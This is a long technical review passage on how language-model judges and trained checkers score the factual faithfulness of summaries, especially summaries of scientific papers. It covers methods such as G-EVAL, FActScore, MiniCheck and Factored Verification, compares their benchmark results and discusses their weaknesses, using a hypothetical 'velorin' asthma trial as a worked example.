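Many tools now offer a judge called G-EVAL, but not all of them calculate the score in the original way. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes weighting by token probabilities as optional, for users who have access to them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the probability of every possible next token. With a closed model, the provider decides whether to return these probabilities, and Galileo's *G-Eval Explained for Chain-of-Thought LLM Evaluation* advises users to test whether they are available for the exact score tokens before committing to a judge.

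*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (October 2026) takes the open-weight approach, using Llama 3.1 8B to score summaries of legal cases from 1 to 5 on relevance and consistency. The researchers read each score from the model's next-token probabilities, so they needed only one pass per quality and no sampling. Their prompt includes a scoring rubric and an instruction to ignore length, both absent from G-EVAL's prompt for consistency. They chose a Llama judge to avoid self-preference, because the summariser was a Qwen model.

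Commercial tools can be simpler. Comet's *summarization consistency*, a judge for checking summaries against their sources, uses GPT-5 nano at a temperature of 0 by default. It returns a written reason and a whole number from 0 to 10, which the software divides by ten. Only 11 scores are possible, so ties are as likely as they were before G-EVAL's averaging. Given Chiang and Lee's results, the written reason is arguably more valuable than the finer scores that averaging would provide.

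The original formula also has a problem with models that reason at length before answering. The reasoning often determines the score before the model writes it, so one score may have a probability close to 1 even though the model could have reasoned differently and reached another. Sampling several complete answers, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-4, would capture this uncertainty better than reading the probabilities once.

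### Beyond news summaries

Liu and colleagues tested G-EVAL on news summaries and conversational replies, and used no data from scientific papers. They chose these datasets because human ratings already existed for them. Crowd workers can check a news summary after a few minutes' reading, but rating a summary of a clinical trial takes someone who can follow the methods and statistics. The news ratings also provide little evidence about errors typical of summaries of papers, such as extending a finding in one group of patients to all patients.

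A judge's correlation with human ratings on one kind of text can be a poor guide to its correlation on another. *SLMEval* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) tested G-EVAL on messages from a to-do-list app, using comparisons by 360 crowd workers as the standard. For daily pep talks, rho was 0.41 without token probabilities and 0.19 with them. For recommendations on organising tasks, it was −0.55 without them and −0.53 with them, so G-EVAL tended to give higher scores to the messages people liked less. Taste matters more in judging such messages than in checking facts, so the result doesn't show that G-EVAL would fail as badly on papers, but a good result on SummEval can't replace a test on the kind of text being scored.

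Daynauth and colleagues propose SLMEval, which corrects a judge's scores with a small number of human preferences. A small version of Llama 3.1 compares responses from two models and scores each response from 1 to 10. SLMEval multiplies each score by a weight assigned to the model that wrote the response, and the response with the higher product wins. The weights are the most even set that fits the human preferences. With only two models, if people prefer model A to model B in 70% of comparisons, the weights are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B.

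With this correction, rho rose to 0.48 for the pep talks and 0.57 for the recommendations. The comparison favours SLMEval, which had access to some human preferences while G-EVAL had none. The correction also gives each model a single weight, which multiplies the scores of all its responses. If model A has a weight of 0.7 and model B 0.3, a response by A that scores 4 beats a response by B that scores 9, since 2.8 is more than 2.7. This can be reasonable for deciding which model is better overall, but it would be useless for scoring a summary of a paper, because a summary with an invented result would score higher if it came from a model with a high weight.

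*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses human ratings in a way that could suit summaries better. A language model proposes criteria for the task, the system adds existing measures from a collection of 48, and regression finds the combination that best predicts fewer than 100 human ratings. The weights apply to the criteria, so each text is still scored individually. For product descriptions, with Qwen3 32B as the judge, tau was 0.38, compared with 0.27 for an ordinary prompt. The gain was not consistent across models. With GPT-4o mini on travel plans, tau was −0.03, compared with 0.20 for the ordinary prompt, although both figures were very uncertain. The main experiments did not include summaries of papers, which would need ratings from people able to check the science.

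## Checking a summary claim by claim

G-EVAL's single score can't show which statement in a summary is wrong. To find out, an evaluator can split the summary into atomic claims, find the relevant passage in the paper for each one, label the claim as supported or unsupported, and combine the labels. Suppose a summary of the velorin trial reads: "Velorin cut night-time symptoms by 18% and improved lung function in 84 adults with mild asthma." It makes at least five claims: velorin reduced night-time symptoms, the reduction was 18%, lung function improved, 84 adults took part, and they had mild asthma. The abstract supports all of them except the claim about lung function.

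Qi and colleagues classify claim-by-claim methods separately from G-EVAL because these methods compare a text with collected evidence. The two categories overlap, since the judge that labels the claims is often a prompted general language model, as in G-EVAL. The main difference is that the judge is given many narrow questions instead of one broad one.

### The share of supported claims

The simplest way to combine the labels is to count them. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims. If a text has *n* claims, and *s*ᵢ is 1 when the source supports claim *i* and 0 when it does not, the score is

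*f* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ)/*n*.

The velorin summary scores 4/5, or 0.8. A model's FActScore is the average of *f* over the texts it writes, excluding prompts it declines to answer.

Min and colleagues developed the method on biographies. They asked three systems to describe 183 people, and freelancers checked each claim against Wikipedia. The biographies averaged 26 to 41 claims, depending on the system. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the claims in InstructGPT's biographies, 58.3% in ChatGPT's and 71.5% in those from Perplexity's search-based system. Checking whole sentences would have been too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. The same method can score a summary's faithfulness, with the paper replacing Wikipedia as the source.

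The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. All three assumptions can fail for scientific papers. Readers can disagree about whether an abstract supports a general statement about asthma patients, as the discussion of overgeneralisation showed. An invented effect size lowers the score no more than a wrong number of hospitals does, though it is a more serious error. An abstract also sometimes disagrees with the paper's own results section.

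Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated it. One model split the text into claims, a search tool retrieved passages from Wikipedia, and a second model labeled each claim true or false. For each of the three systems, the best variant of this method came within two points of the human score. Close averages are limited evidence that the individual labels were right, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out. For InstructGPT's biographies, random labels would have missed the human score by 7.5 points, and ChatGPT with retrieved passages missed it by 5.1. ChatGPT was nevertheless the better judge of individual claims. Its average was off because most of its mistakes were accepting claims that Wikipedia did not support.

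### Small trained checkers

A summary with 30 claims needs 30 verdicts, and getting them from a large model can cost more than writing the summary did. Researchers have therefore trained small models just to check claims. The early ones relied on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

Entailment models work poorly on whole documents because their training examples are mostly pairs of sentences. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support. Given both full texts, an entailment model put the probability that the summary followed from the document at 0.91. SummaC instead scores every summary sentence against every document sentence and keeps the highest score for each summary sentence. In the example, these scores were 0.98, 0.99 and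 0.04, so the unsupported sentence stands out. The simpler version of SummaC then averages them, which gives 0.67. Averaging partly hides the error again. In a ten-sentence summary, nine scores of 0.98 and one of 0.04 would average 0.89.

SummaC can miss support that is spread over several sentences. AlignScore (2023) compares each summary sentence with longer passages. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes AlignScore as a RoBERTa model, trained on data from seven language tasks, that scores each sentence against chunks of about 350 tokens. It keeps the highest score for each sentence and averages these scores.

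Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, trained a checker to combine evidence. Their example is an interview about flight delays. The host says that weather and labour problems are both outside the airlines' control, and the guest agrees about the weather but not about labour. A summary says that some airlines blame both factors "but experts disagree". One of the atomic claims in this summary is that experts disagree about the weather, which is wrong. Detecting the error requires combining the two speakers' remarks.

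To create training data, GPT-3.5 split human-written statements into atomic claims. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported it only when combined. GPT-4 then wrote one document containing all the sentences and others that each left out one sentence, leaving a claim unsupported. Tang and colleagues made further examples by deleting sentences from real documents. They combined the resulting 14,000 artificial examples with 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset.

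"MiniCheck: Efficient Fact-Checking of LLMs on Grounding Documents" introduces LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark assembled from existing collections of human-labelled claims, and tests the checkers on it. The largest MiniCheck model, with 770 million parameters, had a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

The claims in this benchmark are mostly single sentences, and splitting them further hardly helped. GPT-4's accuracy rose by 0.3 points while its cost doubled, and MiniCheck's accuracy fell by 1.4 points. SummaC suggests that splitting a summary into sentences helps more than splitting those sentences into atomic claims. The second split mainly helps a reader see which part of a sentence is wrong.

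### Small checkers and large judges in 2026

LLM-AggreFact now has eleven collections and a public ranking. Its *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* uses "grounded factuality" to mean faithfulness. The table combines published results, and those for SummaC, AlignScore, the first MiniCheck and GPT-4 come from the original ten collections.

| Checker | Parameters | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
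| SummaC, simpler version | 60 million | 67.9 |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 70.4 |
| MiniCheck, first version | 770 million | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | not published | 75.3 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | 77.4 |
| ThinknCheck | 1 billion | 78.1 |
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.45 |
| GauntletScore | three models combined | 79.51 |
| General frontier model, unnamed | not published | 79.63 (on a sample) |

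The last three results come from *GauntletScore* by Hobbs and Hinson (2026), who sell the system of that name. They report a 95% interval of 78.47 to 80.53 for its score, so the order of the top entries means little. The frontier model was tested on a sample of about a tenth of the claims. GauntletScore scored 80.00 on that sample, and the difference between the two was not significant either. Specialised checkers can therefore match a large general model on this benchmark.

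Models with similar balanced accuracy can make different errors. In the sample, the frontier model accepted 79.7% of the supported claims and caught 79.5% of the unsupported ones. A cheaper commercial model, built to answer closed questions, accepted 89.5% and caught 67.8%. At these rates, in a summary with 19 supported claims and one unsupported claim, the frontier model would wrongly reject about four supported claims and the cheaper model about two, but the frontier model would be more likely to catch the unsupported one.

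Hobbs and Hinson's results also support checking a summary sentence by sentence. On summaries of full-length news articles, GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while the cheaper model, which checked each summary as a whole, caught 21. Over half of the improvement came from isolating one wrong detail in a summary of several sentences. But GauntletScore was too strict on statements from Wikipedia. It accepted 71% of the supported claims, compared with 88% for the cheaper model, and often rejected a fair paraphrase or a claim with a trivial detail missing.

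The benchmark's labels are not fully reliable. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) checked 1,749 items from LLM-AggreFact and three other collections and found 117 mislabelled and 159 ambiguous, 16% in total. After they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous items, MiniCheck-7B fell from second to fifth among nine models. In their sample from the news collection that Hobbs and Hinson used, the number of unsupported items fell from 47 to 21. GauntletScore's lead on that collection, 33 against 21, could therefore be partly due to bad labels.

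Seo and colleagues also found that large models did better with nine worked examples in the prompt. With them, OpenAI's o1 scored 88.7 on macro F1, a measure that weights both labels equally, and MiniCheck-7B scored 81.2. The gap was 3.4 points on LLM-AggreFact's items but 15.8 on a collection that includes financial tables and other material requiring several steps of reasoning. This counts against using small checkers on papers, where a claim often depends on a table, a footnote and a definition in the methods section.

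Published results for scientific claims conflict. SciFact is a collection of scientific claims to be checked against abstracts. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) report that MiniCheck-7B had a balanced accuracy of 50.0% on SciFact, no better than guessing. Seo and colleagues report a macro F1 of 89.8 for the same model on 89 SciFact items. The gap is too large to be explained by chance or the choice of measure. Rao and colleagues also report 21.7%, far below guessing, for a version of their own model that gives no reasons, so some of their SciFact results may reflect a technical fault, such as unreadable answers counted as errors.

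MiniCheck's results have been hard to reproduce elsewhere too. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) adapted the released code and got 61.6% on 495 LLM-AggreFact claims, compared with a published 75.0%. Their adaptation may have caused the gap. In the same study, a frontier model still accepted 13% to 14% of the unsupported claims. None of LLM-AggreFact's eleven collections consists of summaries of scientific papers, so it makes sense to test a small checker on some labelled examples before using it on such summaries.

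### Factored Verification and HaluEval

Elicit, a company that makes a research assistant, was one of the first to apply claim-by-claim checking to summaries of papers. *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) describes a method that needs no specially trained checker. A language model is prompted to list all the claims in a summary. Each claim is then checked against the source with a separate prompt, and the answers are combined into an overall probability that the summary is free of errors.

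George and Stuhlmüller first tested the method on the summaries in *HaluEval*, a benchmark by Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023). It contains 10,000 news articles, each with a correct summary and a false one. ChatGPT wrote two false versions of each summary, then chose the more plausible. A judge sees one summary at a time and decides whether it contains a hallucination, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. In the original test, ChatGPT was right 58.5% of the time, even though it had written the errors. George and Stuhlmüller used 4,000 items for their test and another 1,000 to set the decision threshold.

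| Method | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict after a few examples | 58.5% | 30.9% |
| Written reasoning, then a verdict | 61.2% | 75.5% |
| Factored Verification | 71.2% | 76.2% |

The 76.2% score was a record at the time, but splitting the summary into claims contributed little to it. GPT-4 already scored 75.5% when asked to reason before giving one verdict on the whole summary, and a difference of 0.7 points on 4,000 items is about the size of the sampling error. For ChatGPT, the weaker model, splitting added ten points. ChatGPT did worse, at 63.3%, when it listed and checked all the claims in a single answer instead of in separate prompts. George and Stuhlmüller suspect that a peculiarity of the prompt caused GPT-4's score of 30.9%, which is well below guessing.

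HaluEval is also an artificial test. Its summaries are all of news articles, and half of them contain an error that a model inserted on purpose. Errors that a model makes by accident when summarising a clinical trial may be easier or harder to find.

### Multiplying the probabilities

GPT-4 supplied a probability for each claim, and George and Stuhlmüller multiplied them:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

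They classed a summary as hallucinated if *P* fell on the wrong side of the threshold. (The paper has this as "greater than", evidently a slip, since a high *P* means that the summary is probably correct.)

Multiplying the claims' probabilities penalizes long summaries. If a judge gives every claim a probability of 0.95, a summary with ten claims scores 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, and one with twenty scores 0.36. With a threshold of 0.5, the judge would pass a summary with 13 such claims but reject one with 14. It would also pass a summary with three claims rated 0.99, 0.99 and 0.55, since their product is 0.54, even though the last claim has only slightly better than even odds.

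*P* is meant to be the probability that a summary contains no errors, so it should fall as the summary gets longer. But small mistakes in the judge's probabilities also build up. If claims rated 0.95 are right 99% of the time, the true probability that all of twenty claims are right is 0.82, not 0.36. The threshold was less of a problem on HaluEval, because George and Stuhlmüller set it using summaries from the same collection. It would not suit summaries of a different length.

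Multiplication also assumes that the claims are right or wrong independently of one another, an assumption George and Stuhlmüller made for simplicity. For twenty claims that each have a 0.95 chance of being correct, multiplication gives a 0.36 chance that all are correct. Without independence, that chance could be anywhere from zero to 0.95. It is 0.95 if the errors always occur together, and zero if no two errors ever do, because the twenty 5% risks then add up to 100%.

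Errors in summaries probably tend to occur together. If a model confuses the velorin group with the placebo group, every result it reports will be wrong. Min and colleagues found more errors later in a biography and suggest that earlier mistakes partly caused them. The judge's own mistakes can be linked too, such as when several claims depend on the same damaged table. When errors are linked, the product is too low. The share of supported claims needs no assumption about independence, so it is safer for comparing summaries of different lengths. However, it can be too high, because a summary with one serious error among fifty claims still scores 0.98.

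### Counting errors in summaries of eight abstracts

For their main experiment, George and Stuhlmüller took 200 search queries from Elicit, each with the abstracts of eight papers. Four models each wrote a summary that answered the query and cited the papers. To save money, George and Stuhlmüller simplified the method by treating each sentence as one claim, checking only sentences with citations, and showing the judge only the cited abstracts. The best-known results of Factored Verification therefore come from checking sentences rather than atomic claims.

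The researchers then checked about 100 of GPT-4's verdicts by hand. They agreed with all of the "supported" verdicts but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones, so they multiplied all the counts by two thirds.

| Model | Flagged claims per summary | Estimated errors | Estimated errors after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Claude 2 | 2.32 | 1.55 | 0.95 |
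| Claude Instant | 2.35 | 1.57 | 1.24 |

Before revision, 54% of ChatGPT's summaries and 87% of Claude Instant's had at least one flagged claim. Many of the errors were subtle. Some sentences cited two papers when only one supported the claim, slightly exaggerated a finding, or implied a link between two separate findings. Others presented the purpose of a study as its result. For example, one summary said a paper "found" shorter waiting times for some patients, when the abstract said only that the study had investigated the question.

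The estimates are rough. The two-thirds correction comes from GPT-4's verdicts, but only ChatGPT judged the Claude summaries, and nobody measured how often its flags were right. The manual check can't rule out missed errors either. George and Stuhlmüller don't say how many of the 100 verdicts were "supported". If 70 were, finding no mistakes among them would still be compatible with a miss rate of about 4%.

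The figure for GPT-4 also seems to contain a mistake. George and Stuhlmüller averaged the counts of two judges, which their appendix lists as 1.55 and 0.84 for GPT-4's summaries. Those average 1.20, but the published figure is 1.26, which is the average of 1.55 and 0.97, a count for ChatGPT's summaries. With the right numbers, the estimate would be 0.80 errors instead of 0.84.

That correction is minor compared with the judges' disagreement over which model made more errors. GPT-4 flagged more claims in its own summaries than in ChatGPT's (1.55 against 0.89), while ChatGPT flagged slightly fewer in GPT-4's summaries than in its own (0.84 against 0.97).

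Human raters are not necessarily reliable at this task. Contractors without specialist knowledge agreed with each other on only 38% of unsupported claims when Elicit gave them the task. George and Stuhlmüller say they too would probably have missed many of the errors without GPT-4's explanations. But the explanations may also have swayed them, so their 66% agreement could be too high.

### Revising a summary from critiques

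A list of unsupported claims can also help correct a summary. George and Stuhlmüller had a model critique each sentence against the cited abstracts. They then gave the critiques of the unsupported sentences to the summarising model and told it to fix those points and leave the rest alone. By their estimate, this reduced GPT-4's errors from 0.84 to 0.46 per summary.

In plain self-correction, GPT-4 reviewed its whole summary at once and then revised it, and the number of flagged claims rose from 1.55 to 2.13. Separate critiques reduced the number from 1.55 to 0.51, with GPT-4 as the judge in both cases. The comparison is not quite fair, because the self-correction prompt called for "VERY harsh long and detailed" feedback, which may have led GPT-4 to find fault with correct sentences. The prompt for separate critiques allowed it to mark a claim as supported.

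The appendix also shows how far the improvement depended on the choice of judge. The table gives the number of flagged claims per summary.

| Summaries by | Critiques by | GPT-4 as judge | ChatGPT as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | none | 1.55 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 1.19 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.51 | not reported |
| ChatGPT | none | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 0.98 | 0.66 |
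| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

Revision looked most successful when the same model wrote the critiques and judged the result. GPT-4's critiques of ChatGPT's summaries halved the number of errors when GPT-4 was the judge, but lowered it by only 12% when ChatGPT was. ChatGPT's critiques of its own summaries cut errors by a third when ChatGPT was the judge, but GPT-4 found slightly more errors than before. Some of the improvement was therefore specific to the model that wrote the critiques. Some was probably real, since ChatGPT's critiques of GPT-4's summaries reduced the errors GPT-4 found in them by 23%. The fairest judge of a revision is one that had no part in it, preferably a person who knows the subject.

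### What splitting loses

A claim taken out of its summary can lose the context that gives it meaning. Seo and colleagues quote the statement "This is not considered overpopulation", which nobody can check without knowing what "this" refers to. They removed about 42% of the items they collected because a model judged them unverifiable or ambiguous when read alone.

The usual remedy is to rewrite each claim to stand by itself, with names in place of pronouns. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 do this for seven collections. It changed 11% to 57% of the claims, depending on the collection, but GPT-4's accuracy as a checker stayed the same and MiniCheck's fell by 0.6 points. They suggest that a checker can often guess the missing context because the claim and the document are about the same thing. Guessing is easy when a summary covers one paper but riskier when it covers eight, because "the treatment"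 could then refer to any of several drugs.

Splitting can also separate a result from its conditions. In George and Stuhlmüller's sample summary, creatine improved memory in vegetarians but not in meat eaters. If the splitting model produces the claim "creatine improved memory", a strict judge will reject part of a correct sentence, and a lenient one will accept a statement that is too broad. Splitting can also hide an error. The claim that 84 adults took velorin for a year without serious side effects is false because only 30 took it that long, but it passes if the model splits it into "the trial included 84 adults", "patients took velorin for a year" and "there were no serious side effects". For scientific findings, the population, dose and duration should stay in the same claim as the result, even though the claim then contains more than one piece of information.

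Well-formed, supported claims can still mislead when combined. Suppose a summary says, "Velorin cut night-time symptoms. Patients with fewer night-time symptoms make fewer emergency visits." If the paper reports the first statement as a result and the second as background, both are supported. Together, they suggest that velorin prevents emergency visits, which the trial did not measure. Min and colleagues warn that FActScore may not suit text with implicit deception, and a model can create the same effect by accident.

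Finally, a check that starts from the summary can't find what the summary leaves out. Min and colleagues describe a generated biography of Mary I of England whose claims are accurate, but which stops after she is declared illegitimate and never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. "Velorin cut night-time symptoms by 18%" also gets a perfect score, even though it omits that Velorin didn't improve lung function. Shorter summaries have an advantage too, because a model can raise its score by stating only the safest facts. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the average number of claims alongside the score.

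A better remedy is to check in both directions. QuestEval, an earlier method that Laban and colleagues mention, generates questions from both the document and the summary. A claim-based version would list the paper's main findings and look for each one in the summary. Someone would still have to decide which findings are important enough to list.

### Two checks on medical summaries

*FActBench* (Afzal, Vladika and Matthes, 2025) applied claim-by-claim checking to summaries of full medical articles. Six models summarised 1,000 articles from PubMed and wrote lay summaries of another 1,000 from the PLOS journals. One method used GPT-4o mini to check each atomic claim, a second used a small entailment model, and a third accepted a claim only if both models did. Claims that failed against the article could still pass if Wikipedia supported them, so the final scores mix faithfulness to the article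 with general factual accuracy.

Raters with medical training scored the factual correctness of 20 summaries of each kind on a 100-point scale. The table compares their average scores with the share of claims that each method accepted.

| Method | Standard summaries | Lay summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96.9 | 97.6 |
| Entailment model | 85.4 | 91.1 |
| Both must accept | 83.5 | 88.9 |
| Human raters | 84.0 | 88.7 |

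GPT-4o mini accepted nearly everything, and ChatGPT was also lenient in Min and colleagues' test. Afzal and colleagues conclude that the combined method correlates best with experts, but the table compares only averages. A method could match the average while ranking the individual summaries in the wrong order. For answers that models wrote without a source document, the combined method gave 31.3 and the raters gave 62.7, so the two do not always match closely.

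Some of the paper's other figures can't be right as described. For GPT-4o mini's PubMed summaries, checked against the articles alone, the reported share of claims that both models accepted is 86.6%. That share can't exceed the 77.4% that the entailment model accepted. The 86.6% is exactly the average of 77.4% and the 95.8% that GPT-4o mini accepted.

Afzal and colleagues left a comparison with G-EVAL for future work, citing limited resources. A direct test would score the same summaries with both methods and compare each method's scores with the experts' ratings, summary by summary. It would also have to deal with length, since the PLOS articles averaged about 6,700 words and finding the right evidence for a claim is hard in a text that long.

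## Judging a summary of a full-length paper

One sentence in a summary can depend on several parts of a paper. Suppose a summary says, "Velorin cut night-time symptoms by 18% in the 79 adults who finished the trial." The methods section says 84 adults started. A table several pages later gives the 18%, and a footnote says the table leaves out five patients who dropped out. The number 79 appears nowhere in the paper, so a judge must find all three passages and subtract five from 84 to verify the sentence.

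A developer can give the judge the whole paper, a few passages retrieved for each claim, or only the abstract. Each choice leads to different errors.

| Evidence | Correct claims the judge may reject | Wrong claims the judge may accept |
|---|---|---|
| Whole paper | Claims whose evidence it overlooks or misreads in a long text | Claims that resemble a result for another group or outcome |
| Retrieved passages | Claims whose evidence the search missed, or that need several passages together | Claims that match a passage but ignore a limit stated elsewhere |
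| Abstract alone | Details found only in the body of the paper | Claims that fit the abstract but that the results section limits |

A judge given only the abstract would probably mark the velorin sentence as unsupported, because the abstract mentions 84 adults but not the dropouts. That verdict would be wrong, since the full paper supports the sentence. The abstract is enough evidence only when the summariser saw nothing else, as in Elicit's test of summaries based on eight abstracts.

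### LongDocFACTScore and retrieved passages

Retrieval was first used to get around a limit on input length. In 2023, most automatic measures relied on models that accepted only short inputs, so the software cut off the rest of a long document, on average more than half of it. *LongDocFACTScore* (Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou, 2023) proposed comparing each summary sentence with the most similar parts of the full text instead.

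Their software first turns every sentence in the summary and the paper into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each summary sentence, it picks the three sentences in the paper with the most similar vectors and adds the sentences just before and after each one. BARTScore then scores the summary sentence against each of these three snippets. The method keeps the highest of the three scores and averages the results over the *J* sentences of the summary:

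score = (1/*J*) Σ max(*m*ⱼ₁, *m*ⱼ₂, *m*ⱼ₃),

where *m*ⱼₖ is the score of sentence *j* against snippet *k*. BARTScore's values are logarithms of probabilities, so they are negative, and values closer to zero are better. If one sentence scores −1.2, −2.0 and −3.1, and another scores −2.8, −3.0 and −3.4, the summary's score is the average of −1.2 and −2.8, or −2.0.

Using three snippets instead of one barely changed the correlation with human ratings (tau of 0.610 against 0.605). Comparing each summary sentence with every sentence in the paper lowered tau to 0.575 and took 134 seconds instead of 8 for 15 summaries. Tau fell possibly because a larger pool is more likely to contain an irrelevant snippet that happens to score well.

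Because the method keeps only the best single score, it never combines evidence. No snippet on its own supports the claim about 79 adults, so that sentence would get a low score even if the search found all the right passages.

### What the LongSciVerify raters saw

To test the method, Bishop and colleagues built a collection called LongSciVerify. Three systems each summarised 15 articles from PubMed and 15 from arXiv, producing 90 summaries. Three raters labelled each summary, and the published total of 270 counts each summary once per rater.

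The PubMed raters were clinicians or in the last years of clinical training. Most of the arXiv articles were about physics, and their raters had at least a first degree in a physical science, but not necessarily in physics. Krippendorff's alpha for single sentences was 0.76 on the PubMed half and 0.54 on the arXiv half. For whole summaries, scored as the average of their sentence labels, it was 0.82 and 0.70.

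However, the raters did not read the papers. For each summary, they judged three sampled sentences, each shown beside the two most similar snippets from the source. Software chose these snippets by comparing sentence vectors, much as LongDocFACTScore does. The raters could therefore make the same mistakes as a judge that is given retrieved passages.

The published example of a rating form seems to contain a rating error. A summary said that the gene fimH was present in 98% of *E. coli* samples from urinary infections, and the rater marked the sentence as supported. But the snippet attributes the 98% to "another study", whereas a reader of the summary would take it as the paper's own result. With the results section, the rater could have checked what the paper itself found.

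The table gives Kendall's tau between each method's scores and the human ratings. The last column covers LongEval, 40 summaries of PubMed articles whose raters had the whole article. Bishop and colleagues tested the first eight methods. They did not run a GPT-based judge on these papers and only repeated G-EVAL's published results for short news articles. The other results, including those for GPT-4o, come from *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (Zhong and Litman, 2025).

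| Method | LongSciVerify, PubMed | LongSciVerify, arXiv | LongEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE, single words | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| ROUGE, word pairs | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE, longest shared sequence | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| BERTScore (similarity of word vectors) | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| FactCC (trained sentence classifier) | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.14 |
| QuestEval | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| BARTScore | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
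| LongDocFACTScore | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| First MiniCheck, whole summary at once | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| First MiniCheck, sentence by sentence | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| AlignScore | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| InFusE (entailment model) | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

LongDocFACTScore leads on both halves of LongSciVerify, but each half has only 45 summaries, so a lead of 0.02 to 0.09 over the best later methods means little. Its fall to 0.29 on LongEval is harder to dismiss, since GPT-4o and MiniCheck-7B stayed above 0.5 there. The most likely explanation is that LongDocFACTScore and the LongSciVerify raters relied on similar snippets, which made their verdicts more alike. This isn't proven, because the collections also differ in other ways, including the systems that wrote the summaries. I would still give the LongEval column more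 weight for judging summaries of whole papers, despite its small size.

The LongEval raters also agreed less, with an alpha of 0.61 for whole summaries, compared with 0.82 on the PubMed half of LongSciVerify. Raters probably agree more easily when they all see the same few sentences than when each has to search the article.

### How much context to retrieve

A retrieved sentence may make sense only with its neighbours, so the amount of surrounding text affects the score. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, varied this amount for six automatic measures. When they added two sentences from each side of every retrieved sentence, AlignScore's average rose from 0.15 to 0.27 on answers based on computer science papers. MiniCheck-7B's average fell from 0.17 to 0.15 on the same answers, but rose from 0.47 to 0.60 on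 summaries of court judgments.

The study had no human labels for these texts, so a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate. Still, MiniCheck-7B gave expert-written summaries of science fiction stories average scores of only 0.11 to 0.19 out of 1, which suggests that retrieval causes many false alarms. A sentence that condenses several scenes, or several experiments, has no single matching passage to retrieve.

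Where the software cuts the source also matters, because AlignScore's fixed-length chunks can separate a result from the paragraph that explains it. Zhong and Litman instead cut each article at breaks in its argument. With these cuts, AlignScore's tau rose from 0.37 to 0.44 on LongEval but fell from 0.55 to 0.52 on the PubMed half of LongSciVerify, so the benefit is uncertain.

### Why a correct summary is poor evidence

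Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much less accurate model judges are without the source. They gave three commercial models 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, first alone and then with the source documents. Balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the documents and 0.775 to 0.795 with them.

Another of their experiments resembles judging a summary from the paper's abstract. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked 632 sentences from news summaries in the FRANK collection, about half of which contained errors. Besides the summary, it received the article, a correct summary written by a person, both, or neither.

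| Evidence shown to the judge | Errors caught | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Human summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article and human summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |

Giving the judge the article helped mainly by preventing false alarms. Giving it the human summary worked no better than giving it no evidence, because the summary left out most of the article and the judge flagged correct sentences about the missing parts. An abstract also summarizes its paper correctly but leaves most of it out, so a judge given only the abstract would probably make the same mistake. The mistake might be less common for papers, since model summaries often follow the abstract closely.

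More surprisingly, giving the judge the human summary along with the article removed most of the article's benefit. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge compared the two short texts because that was easier than searching the article, but they did not test this. Repeat runs gave almost the same figures, but they all used one judge and one collection. A full paper usually includes its own abstract, so a judge given the whole text could likewise compare the summary with the abstract instead of searching the rest. Running the judge with and without the abstract would show whether this happens.

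False alarms do further damage if a model revises its text in response. In a test of following instructions, a program measured the share of requirements that a model's responses met. The share fell from 84% to 70% after the model revised its responses using reports from a judge that had not seen the instructions. Simply telling the model to revise raised the share to 87%. A judge that sees only the abstract has more information than that judge had, but its false alarms could still lead a summariser to delete correct details.

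### When part of the source is enough

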